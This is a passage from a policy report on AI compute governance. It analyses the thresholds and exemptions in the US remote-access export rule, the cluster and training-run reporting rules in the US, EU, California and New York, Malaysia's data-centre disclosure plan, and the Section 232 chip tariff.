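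Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' scores. An H100 scores 15,832, so a data centre can give Chinese companies access to up to 757 of them without exceeding the limit. According to National Law Review, 95 eight-chip H100 servers, 334 B200s or four GB300 racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's B300 chips, would exceed it.

The limit applies to the combined speed of the chips, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A company can rent 750 H100s for five years and stay below it, but would exceed it by renting 760 for an afternoon.

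It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers' chips together. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a single total for all of a data centre's Chinese customers. A small firm's access could then depend on how many other Chinese firms use the same provider. For example, a cloud provider with a hundred Chinese customers, each renting one server of eight H100s, would be over the limit. National Law Review describes the limit in terms of access for "a company", which would give each customer its own limit of 12 million.

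### Chips that don't count

Section 744.24 covers only listed chips and the equipment that contains them, so an exporter never needs a licence under it for a gaming card such as the RTX 5090D, even if the card is going to a data centre that serves only Chinese companies.

If cards already in the data centre counted towards the 12 million, they could trigger the requirement for other chips, but they probably don't count. WilmerHale defines aggregate TPP as the sum over the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, which leaves out unlisted cards. National Law Review's shorter description, "across all the chips in a group", could include them, but WilmerHale's definition fits better with the rest of the section, which deals only with listed items.

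If that is right, a data centre could rent 100,000 RTX 5090Ds to a Chinese company and its official total would be zero. The cards' combined TPP would be 475 million, about 40 times the limit. The standard RTX 5090 does count, and about 1,790 of them reach the limit.

The H20 may be the more important omission. It was designed to fall just outside 3A090, so H20s in a Malaysian data centre would also not count towards the total, even though each one can generate text for a single user faster than an H100. BIS has some room to respond, because the rule lets it tell companies by letter that they need a licence for "specified" items.

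### Linked data centres and main users

The 12 million limit applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", because an operator could otherwise avoid it by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough for facilities to count as linked. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

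A second control has no minimum quantity. Since October 2023, § 744.23 has required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS now reads that phrase to include a company that is the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre. Holland & Knight reports that this means using more than 50 per cent of the data centre's total computing power. The table applies both tests to four imaginary data centres, each with one Chinese customer.

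| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company uses | Its aggregate TPP | Its share | Licence needed to supply the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | 40% | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | Yes, under the older control |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | Yes, under the new control |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 million | 100% | Yes, under the older control |

The exemption for small quantities helps a Chinese company only if other customers use at least half of the data centre. A hall of 100 H100s built for one Chinese start-up needs a licence, even though the start-up could use many more H100s in a large shared data centre without one.

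BIS insists that the 50 per cent test is what the 2023 text always meant, and it tells companies that have broken it to report themselves. Lawyers are sceptical. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable", and National Law Review ridicules the idea that a prohibition existed for three years without anyone noticing. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. A court could therefore find that BIS lacks the authority for parts of the rule, possibly including the 12 million limit.

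### Duties before and after the sale

Companies do most of the work of applying the limit. A chip supplier that wants to show it had no "knowledge" of a forbidden use has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or the other listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

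Indirect access also counts. Holland & Knight gives the example of a customer from outside the embargoed countries that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. A data centre in Johor might therefore have to ask a Singaporean software firm who its clients are. This closes an easy way around the limit, but it requires small firms to disclose commercial relationships to the companies that supply their data centres.

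The limit continues to apply after delivery. Suppose an operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, loses some of those customers, and a year later offers a Chinese company the use of 800 chips. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. An operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them needs one too. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement in advance.

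Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to the covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't say which existing prohibition such a licence would lift and doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million in mind. As of early December 2026, the 90 days have not ended, so there is no evidence yet of how many operators will apply or how many applications BIS will approve.

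BIS also threatens measures against governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. These threats may prevent more evasion than the paperwork does, because officials in Malaysia or Brazil can inspect a local data centre far more easily than a chip supplier in California can.

### Exemptions with no upper limit

Some computing power falls outside the rule regardless of quantity. The clearest case is the "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which products, services or content to show a user based on past behaviour, purchases or the features of the items. Examples include the software behind an online shop's suggestions or a video app's feed. A data centre can supply a Chinese company with any number of chips for this purpose, as long as someone files a report with BIS.

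BIS justifies the exemption by saying that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". This is plausible up to a point. A system that ranks shoes for online shoppers doesn't help anyone design a weapon. Chinese platforms such as ByteDance and Alibaba also need a lot of computing power near their foreign users, so without the exemption the rule would restrict ordinary retail and entertainment in much of Asia.

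The chips in a recommender cluster can also train a language model. To address this, the definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendation, and it excludes anything that generates new content. A shop that uses the same system to write its product descriptions would lose the exemption. But compliance depends on what the customer runs from hour to hour, which a report filed at the start can't show. A company that trained a language model on such a cluster at night would be breaking the rule through diversion rather than using a lawful gap, and the operator would have to monitor the customer's workloads to catch it.

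The law firms also describe the scope of the exemption differently. WilmerHale says it applies when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender system. Holland & Knight says it exempts the computing power that serves such systems, which would let a company run a huge recommender and still use up to 12 million TPP for something else in the same building.

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other newly restricted countries, unless the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, the supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report identifies the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the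 quantity and the date.

An American cloud company can therefore ship 50,000 chips to its Malaysian data centre with a monthly report, while a Malaysian university generally needs a licence for its first H100. The exemption rests on the assumption that American companies are less likely to lose track of chips, which seems fair, and the reports give BIS a record to check. American companies must still follow the rest of the rule, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs a licence like any other data centre.

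Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. As National Law Review explains, the rule doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from an American site. So it restricts the company's use of a thousand rented H100s in Singapore but not in Texas. American authorities can at least inspect the Texas site and order its owner to end the rental.

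### What 760 H100s can train

The value of the exempt amount depends on how much training it can do. Take 760 H100s, each capable of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and assume that they reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice. In 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

The table shows how long this cluster would take to repeat some well-known training runs. The totals for Llama 2 and DeepSeek V3 use the same approximation as the earlier table of internet training runs, counting only active weights. The others are published estimates.

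| Model | Training operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 | 19 days |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 × 10^23 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Grok 4 | 6 × 10^26 | 63 years |

The DeepSeek figure is a little optimistic, because this cluster would need about five months to provide the chip-hours the company reported. Even so, a Chinese developer could train a model of that size at a single site without a licence, as long as the data centre had enough other customers. At the rental price Sastry and colleagues assumed, renting the cluster for 90 days would cost about $9 million.

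Whether this is too generous depends on which danger the limit is meant to address. A company can't match the frontier with 757 H100s, because training Grok 4 took over 250 times the computation they can supply in 90 days, and newer models probably need more. But BIS says the rule is meant to keep amounts of computing power useful for "training or running" advanced models out of forbidden uses, and running a model takes far less than training one. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, which at 8 bits each fill the memory of nine H100s. The 757 H100s could therefore hold 84 copies, or somewhat fewer with room for users' text. That is enough to serve a large company or to process a great many documents for an intelligence agency.

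Some groups of chips also count as equal under TPP even though their capabilities differ. The next table shows the largest number of each chip that fits under the limit and the group's combined capabilities, based on published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Number under the limit | Combined 16-bit speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
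| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 750 | 2,500 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 750 | 3,600 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 750 | 3,400 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 750 | 2,700 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 500 | 1,800 |

For 16-bit training, it hardly matters which of the first four a customer chooses. The B300 does worse because its TPP comes from its very high 4-bit speed, and at 16 bits it's no faster than a B200. The H200 is the best choice for generating text because it has about 40 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100 for the same TPP. A Chinese company that wants to serve models from within its allowance would therefore do better to rent H200s than the newest chips.

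Developers could do much more training within the allowance by using shorter numbers. TPP depends on bit length, so the limit allows twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and four times as many 4-bit operations if the chip supports them. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. If developers learn to train large models mostly in 4 bits without losing quality, the same allowance could cover up to four times as much training as calculated above.

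### Using several sites

Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s at each of ten data centres that belong to different operators. Its 7,570 chips could together perform 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, slightly more than GPT-4's training run used. Because of the 50 per cent test, each site would need at least 1,514 H100s, with other customers using the rest. Large cloud data centres easily meet that condition.

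If the company joined the sites for one training run, they would look very much like linked data centres, and their total of 120 million TPP would be ten times the limit. If it kept them apart, it couldn't train one GPT-4-scale model in the usual way, but it could run the many experiments that developers do before a large training run, each at a different site, and serve customers from all ten.

Reasoning models make the boundary harder to draw. Prime Intellect showed with INTELLECT-2 that scattered machines can generate attempts at problems while others adjust the weights. Nine sites could generate attempts and send them as text to a tenth, which would periodically return an updated model. The sites' owners would have only a customer in common. BIS could argue that the sites form a unified whole, since the definition includes digital links. The operators could reply that they don't balance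 workloads among themselves and that a customer moving its own files over the internet doesn't link their buildings.

Even if BIS won that argument, someone would have to notice the arrangement. Each operator knows what the company rents from it, and each chip supplier asks about the data centre it is selling to, but the duties described above don't appear to require anyone to add up what one Chinese company rents around the world. The company could also rent through affiliates. The ownership checks should reveal them, but an affiliate's use of 300 chips is legal by itself.

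Power use won't reveal the arrangement. Based on the figure that Sastry and colleagues use for a large cluster, 760 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A cluster at the new limit is far too small for an analyst to identify on a satellite image, particularly inside a shared building.

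### Larger and smaller allowances

The United States has considered larger exemptions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a Low Processing Performance exception, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes as allowing up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year to any one final recipient. That is about 1,700 H100s, which an exporter could split into any number of shipments. The November rule removed this exception along with the Diffusion Rule's other licence exemptions for small orders and close allies.

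According to press reports, a later draft, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, would have given easier terms to exports of up to 1,000 GB300s. If "GB300" here means a single B300 chip, 1,000 of them would fill about 14 racks and have a combined TPP of 54 million, four and a half times the new limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would exempt only clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Owners of larger clusters would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor.

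| Allowance | Amount | In H100s, by TPP | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Processing Performance | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | Chips delivered to one recipient in a year | Never enforced, removed November 2026 |
| Draft export rule | 1,000 GB300s | 3,400 | Chips exported on easier terms | Withdrawn March 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP | 757 | Access for Chinese and other covered companies at one site or linked sites | In force |
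| Draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | A cluster anywhere, whoever owns it | Proposal |

These amounts serve different purposes, so comparing them directly can mislead. WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP limit "notably low" because the 2025 exception allowed more than twice as much. But that exception let buyers own the chips, and it was meant for countries that the US government considered reasonably safe, not for Chinese companies. For companies that the export controls target, 12 million TPP is a fairly generous allowance.

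The treaty's limit of 16 H100s follows from its ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Under the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would take five years to perform that many operations, which would give inspectors many chances to find out. With 760 H100s it takes 39 days. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, even a small developer with an unusually good method, whereas BIS is trying to slow down particular countries. Under the stricter limit, inspectors would have to deal with many university departments and small companies, since two ordinary eight-chip servers use up the whole allowance.

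### The case for small allowances, and the weak points

When the White House announced the 2025 exception, it said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. If so, an allowance removes most of the paperwork while leaving most of the computing power under control, because a few very large buyers own most of the chips. Licensing officers have to examine each application individually, so exempting a hospital's order for two servers gives them more time to investigate a shell company's order for two thousand.

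The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also argues that foreign organisations may find beneficial uses for AI that American companies wouldn't find by themselves, for example in medicine, education and climate modelling.

The November rule applies this reasoning unevenly. A Chinese game company can rent 100 H100s in a shared Singapore data centre without a licence. A Singaporean hospital that wants to buy eight probably needs a licence, because BIS removed the Low Processing Performance exception in the same document that added Singapore to the list of restricted destinations. This difference is partly justified because smugglers can carry off chips that a hospital owns but not rented access. Still, a small purchase allowance for known institutions in the five countries would have added little security risk.

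A weakness specific to purchase allowances is that they add up. A single recipient that used the 2025 exception fully for three years would have had about 5,100 H100s, and ten shell companies could have collected 17,000 in a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The new limit on remote access doesn't add up in this way because it applies to what customers can use at any one time.

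The law firms' complaints are mostly about cost and uncertainty. Holland & Knight describes a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud providers. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of adding up sites are key issues for industry to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. These firms advise companies that sell or rent chips, so they have reason to stress the burden. But their doubts about the wording are fair, since their own summaries differ on what the limit covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

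Lowering the limit would do little to prevent splitting, because a company that can rent from ten data centres can probably rent from twenty. Counting by customer would be more useful. BIS could require foreign data centres to report every rental of more than, say, a million TPP (about 63 H100s) to a covered company, and then add up each company's rentals. Small customers would keep their exemption, and officials would see when a company rents 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS would have more reports to read, however, and operators outside the United States might refuse to send them.

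## Reporting rules for computing clusters and training runs

A reporting rule lets people buy and use chips freely but requires some of them to tell a government what they own or how they are using it. Its exemptions determine what goes unreported. Some rules require the owner of a large enough cluster to declare it, while others require a developer to declare any training run above a certain number of operations, whatever hardware it uses. The November remote-access rule also requires reports, but as a condition of supplying chips.

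### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on computing clusters and training runs. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) provisionally defines a reportable cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". Owners had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

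The speed condition excluded almost every cluster. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16. The order didn't specify a bit length and, unlike the export-control score, didn't correct for it. The phrase "theoretical maximum" points to the fastest format, and developers do train in 8 bits, so about 50,000 is the better reading for the H100. The range is wider for newer chips. Reaching the threshold takes about 7,400 of Nvidia's B300s at 4 bits but 44,000 at 16.

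The table applies the definition to some real and imaginary clusters, using published chip specifications.

| Cluster | Peak at 8 bits (operations per second) | Peak at 16 bits | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus in September 2024, 100,000 H100s | 2.0 × 10^20 | 9.9 × 10^19 | Only at 8 bits |
| El Capitan, about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips | 8.7 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^19 | No |
| Frontier, about 37,600 AMD MI250X chips | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 | No |
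| A cloud site with 100,000 Intel Xeon 6980P CPUs | 5.2 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^19 | No |
| Two linked sites with 40,000 H100s each | 7.9 × 10^19 per site | 4.0 × 10^19 per site | No |

Colossus was the largest known AI cluster when it opened, but measured at 16-bit precision it would have fallen 1 per cent short of the 10^20 reporting threshold. El Capitan and Frontier are US government supercomputers for scientific and weapons research. El Capitan is so close to the threshold that whether it crosses depends on which chip speed its owner uses. Sellers often quote doubled speeds that assume a chip can skip zeros, and at those speeds El Capitan would be well above the threshold.

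The networking condition mainly exempted ordinary cloud sites, where many web servers have links of 100 gigabits per second or less, which is enough to send pages to customers. The order counted machines as connected "transitively", so two machines belonged to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joined them. An owner could therefore have divided a hall of 80,000 H100s into two halves joined only by slow links, and neither half would have been reportable. The split would slow ordinary training, but the methods described earlier for training over the internet would reduce the slowdown.

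Because of the single-site condition, the rule didn't cover the two linked sites in the last row, although together they would be well over the threshold. Google reported in December 2023, weeks after the order, that it had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

The words "for training AI" are the least clear. If they describe the kind of speed to count, the rule excludes the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need but covers a cluster that only runs finished models. If they describe the cluster's purpose, an owner could avoid reporting by saying the machines serve customers, and would have to report later if their use changed.

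The order also required reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that fits well with the one for clusters. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need most of a year, and its owner would have to report the run but not the cluster.

American cloud companies were also to report foreign customers who trained large models, but this separate duty lacked this backup. Its default test required both a run above 10^26 operations and a cluster above the threshold. A foreign customer who rented a cluster 10 per cent below the threshold would have finished the same run in 32 days, and the cloud company would not have had to report it.

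### The BIS proposal of 2024

BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required American companies and individuals to notify BIS every quarter of any cluster or training run above the reporting threshold, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about topics such as safety tests and the protection of model weights, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

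The proposal changed the cluster definition in three ways. First, it dropped the single-site condition, so data centres joined by fast links could count as one cluster. Second, it specified that speed must be measured "without sparsity", so owners shouldn't use the doubled figures, and El Capitan would clearly have been below the threshold. Third, it raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. This would have excluded older clusters with 200-gigabit links, but H100 clusters, the main targets, would still have been covered because they usually have 400-gigabit links.

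The text still didn't specify whether the 300 gigabits applied to one cable or to all of a machine's links together. It also didn't specify a bit length, and it still used the term "data center networking", which an owner could argue excludes the long-distance lines between sites.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all large technology companies, were above the thresholds for models and clusters. It noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

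President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry, so it may still have had the power to collect the reports after the instruction to do so was revoked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the proposal still at the "Final Rule Stage" in the department's spring 2025 agenda. A later summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't list it among the planned, completed or withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence, but BIS seems never to have finished the rule.

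### Counting the training run

Current laws in Europe and the United States base reporting duties on the model and the computation used to train it. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. Epoch AI counted over 30 models that had passed the threshold by June 2025.

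The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to estimate the total. One method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average share of the peak achieved

The other method starts from the model and uses the approximation introduced earlier, six operations per weight per token. Under the guidelines, developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. The total is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main run.

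California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold.

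The revenue test is itself an exemption. A start-up with almost no revenue could raise the $520 million estimated earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, and it would still have only the lighter duties in California.

| Rule | What has to be declared | Line | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Clusters at one site; training runs | 10^20 operations per second; 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
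| BIS proposal | Clusters, including linked sites; training runs | The same | Apparently never finished |
| EU AI Act | Models, by training computation | 10^25 operations | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Models, by training computation | 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Models, by training computation | 10^26 operations | From January 2027 |

### One run on two kinds of chip

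Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 2,500 H100s and 10,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards. For the EU estimate, the developer calculates each group's compute separately and adds the results. This example assumes what share of its peak speed each group reaches, with a lower share for the gaming cards because their links are slower.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,500 | 10,000 |
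| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 210 trillion |
| Average share of the peak | 40% | 25% |
| Operations in 90 days | 7.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 |

The total is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the developer has to notify the Commission. Neither group of chips would have reached the threshold alone. The formula counts operations on the gaming cards and the H100s in the same way, regardless of the market each chip was made for, even though export law treats the two very differently. Hardware that is exempt from export controls can therefore still help push a training run over the notification threshold.

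The executive order's cluster definition didn't distinguish between kinds of chip either, but it would not have covered this run. The whole cluster has a peak of roughly 10^19 operations per second at 8-bit precision, a tenth of the reporting threshold.

The share of peak speed is the weakest number in the formula because only someone with the training logs can check it, while chip counts and peak speeds are easy to check against invoices and data sheets. If the developer in the example claimed that the gaming cards reached only 10 per cent of their peak, the total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24 and the developer would no longer have to notify. A regulator could test that claim using the estimate based on the model. If the model had 100 billion weights and the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10^25, which would contradict the claim. Many developers publish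 neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens, so the regulator would have to ask for them.

### What the rules miss

A rule based on training runs depends on developers reporting them, because outsiders can't count the operations a run used. A register of clusters would help, because an official who knew that a company owned 50,000 H100s could ask how it had used them over the past month. The EU and California thresholds don't come with such a register.

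Many capable models also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek V3's training run used about a third as much computation as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth as much as California's. A company can also build on someone else's open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes over the developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. If the original took 2 × 10^25 operations, the company could add 6 × 10^24 without having to notify anyone.

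The largest omission may be the computation used to run models. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion active weights reaches 10^26 operations, California's training threshold, after 500 trillion tokens. Google said in July 2025 that its products were processing 980 trillion tokens a month. If a model of that size processed them all, it would perform about twice the threshold every month, and none of it would count. The omission is more serious for reasoning models, which give better answers when they use more computation on each question. Two companies with the same model can then have very different capabilities if one has ten times the hardware to run it on.

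A cluster rule can cover this computation because it applies to machines regardless of what they are running. This holds only if "for training AI" describes the type of computing speed and not the owner's purpose. Cluster rules are much worse at catching training on many separate or smaller machines. The executive order was right to combine cluster rules with training-run rules, but its cluster threshold was so high that few owners would have had to report.

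### Malaysia's plan for data centres

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the government would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the government also wants to know where each data centre is and which operators and large cloud companies are involved. Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 have opened.

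The main purpose is to catch chip diversion. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then sent them abroad. Malaysia has restricted exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, but its trade ministry doesn't yet have details of data-centre operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

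The plan already exempts some chips. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that the duty "will only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls". If he means the chips listed in 3A090, a data centre could install any number of H20s or RTX 5090Ds without declaring them. Malaysia's rule would then have the same gaps as the American list, including any that BIS creates later, and the government's figures would understate the computing power in the country. But the exemption spares operators with ordinary graphics cards the paperwork, and the government wouldn't have to write its own chip list.

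The electricity figures could in principle reveal missing chips. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but uses hardly any power, the chips probably aren't there. According to *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, in Tom's Hardware, the method can probably only raise suspicion. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, chips often draw less than their rating, and cooling and other equipment add an amount that varies from site to site. Chips may also be switched on long after they are imported. The article concludes that officials would need physical inventories or a way to track individual processors, and notes that Johari didn't say whether the law would require serial numbers or inspections.

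The exemption weakens the electricity check further. A smuggler who removed 1,000 H100s could replace them with about 1,200 RTX 5090Ds, which together draw the same 700 kilowatts at a small fraction of the price. The power readings would stay the same, and nobody would have to declare the new cards.

### Secrecy, privacy and the case for a high line

Companies object to reporting mainly because it gathers their secrets in one place. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, supported the aim of the BIS proposal but wanted it to explain how the agency would protect the data. BIS planned to receive notifications by email, and the association asked for a safer channel. It also asked BIS to collect only essential data and requested an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production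 Act, but that promise would not protect them from hackers.

MIRI (2024), the institute behind the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, shares this concern even though it wants far stricter controls on AI. It warned that reports could contain "algorithmic secrets", such as methods that let a model learn much faster, and that foreign governments might try to steal them. It recommended several levels of confidentiality, with the strictest protection for such methods. This is a good reason to keep reports on clusters separate from reports on models. A list of chips and addresses reveals much less about a company's training methods than answers about training would, so more officials could safely see it.

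In Malaysia, the obstacle is the operators' contracts. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the same newspaper that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies, which rent space and power to other firms for their machines, may not even know who uses the chips. Requiring the building's owner to report can therefore produce a reliable count of racks and megawatts but a poor list of users.

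Privacy matters most when a rule applies regardless of how much computing power is involved. The executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second was far beyond any private person's means. But another part of the order required Commerce to propose identity checks for foreigners who opened accounts with foreign resellers of American cloud services, however little computing power they wanted. The resellers would have had to keep names, payment details and the IP addresses customers logged in from. Commerce could have exempted particular resellers or types of account, but without an exemption, a customer renting a small server for a website would have left the same records as one training a frontier model.

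The remaining complaints are about effort. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which CCIA said "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual instead of quarterly reports. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, asked BIS to adjust the rule so that it wouldn't hold back open-source models. The burden argument is weak for the companies BIS had in mind. Even ten times the official estimate would occupy about two full-time employees at each company, and these companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. The argument would be much stronger if the reporting threshold were low enough to include a university with 500 H100s, which may have no compliance staff.

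The best argument for a high reporting threshold is that, with at most 15 companies reporting, officials can read every answer, ask follow-up questions and notice when something is missing. If thousands of companies reported, most reports would go unread, and the agency would hold a large amount of sensitive data it had little use for.

A high threshold covers more models as training runs grow, though. When BIS wrote its proposal in 2024, virtually no model in use had passed 10^26 operations. By the estimate used earlier, Grok 4 reached six times that number in 2025. If the threshold stays fixed, the reporting duty will spread from a few frontier developers to much of the industry, as the MTOPS limits once spread from supercomputers to desktops. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's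 definitions every year from 2027. Raising a threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it also exempts models that were worrying enough to report when they were new.

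## Tariffs on AI chips and their exemptions by use

Since 15 January 2026, companies importing certain AI chips into the United States have had to tell customs what the chips are for, because the use determines whether they pay a 25 per cent tariff. President Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* in the Federal Register (2026), presents the tariff as a way to encourage domestic production, because the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs.

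### Three filters

The tariff applies to a product only if it has a covered customs code, contains a chip that meets the performance criteria, and is not for an exempt use.

Every import has a code in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the US version of an international list of goods. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariff covers subheadings 8471.50 (processing units of computers), 8471.80 (certain other computer units) and 8473.30 (computer parts and accessories). It doesn't cover heading 8542, which is for bare integrated circuits. The tariff can therefore apply to an H200 on its circuit board but apparently not to the same chip before assembly. This matters little in practice because, as Pillsbury points out, most chips enter the country inside other products.

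The second filter is performance. The product must be, or contain, a logic chip in one of two bands:

- a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second

The TPP formula is the one used in export controls. The table applies the bands to several chips, using their makers' published specifications.

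| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | Below both bands |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Outside, too little bandwidth |
| H200 NVL | 13,364 | 4,800 | Outside, TPP too low |
| H200 SXM | 15,832 | 4,800 | In the first band |
| MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | Outside, too little bandwidth |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | In the second band |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both bands |
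| Rubin | At least 140,000 | 22,000 | Above both bands |

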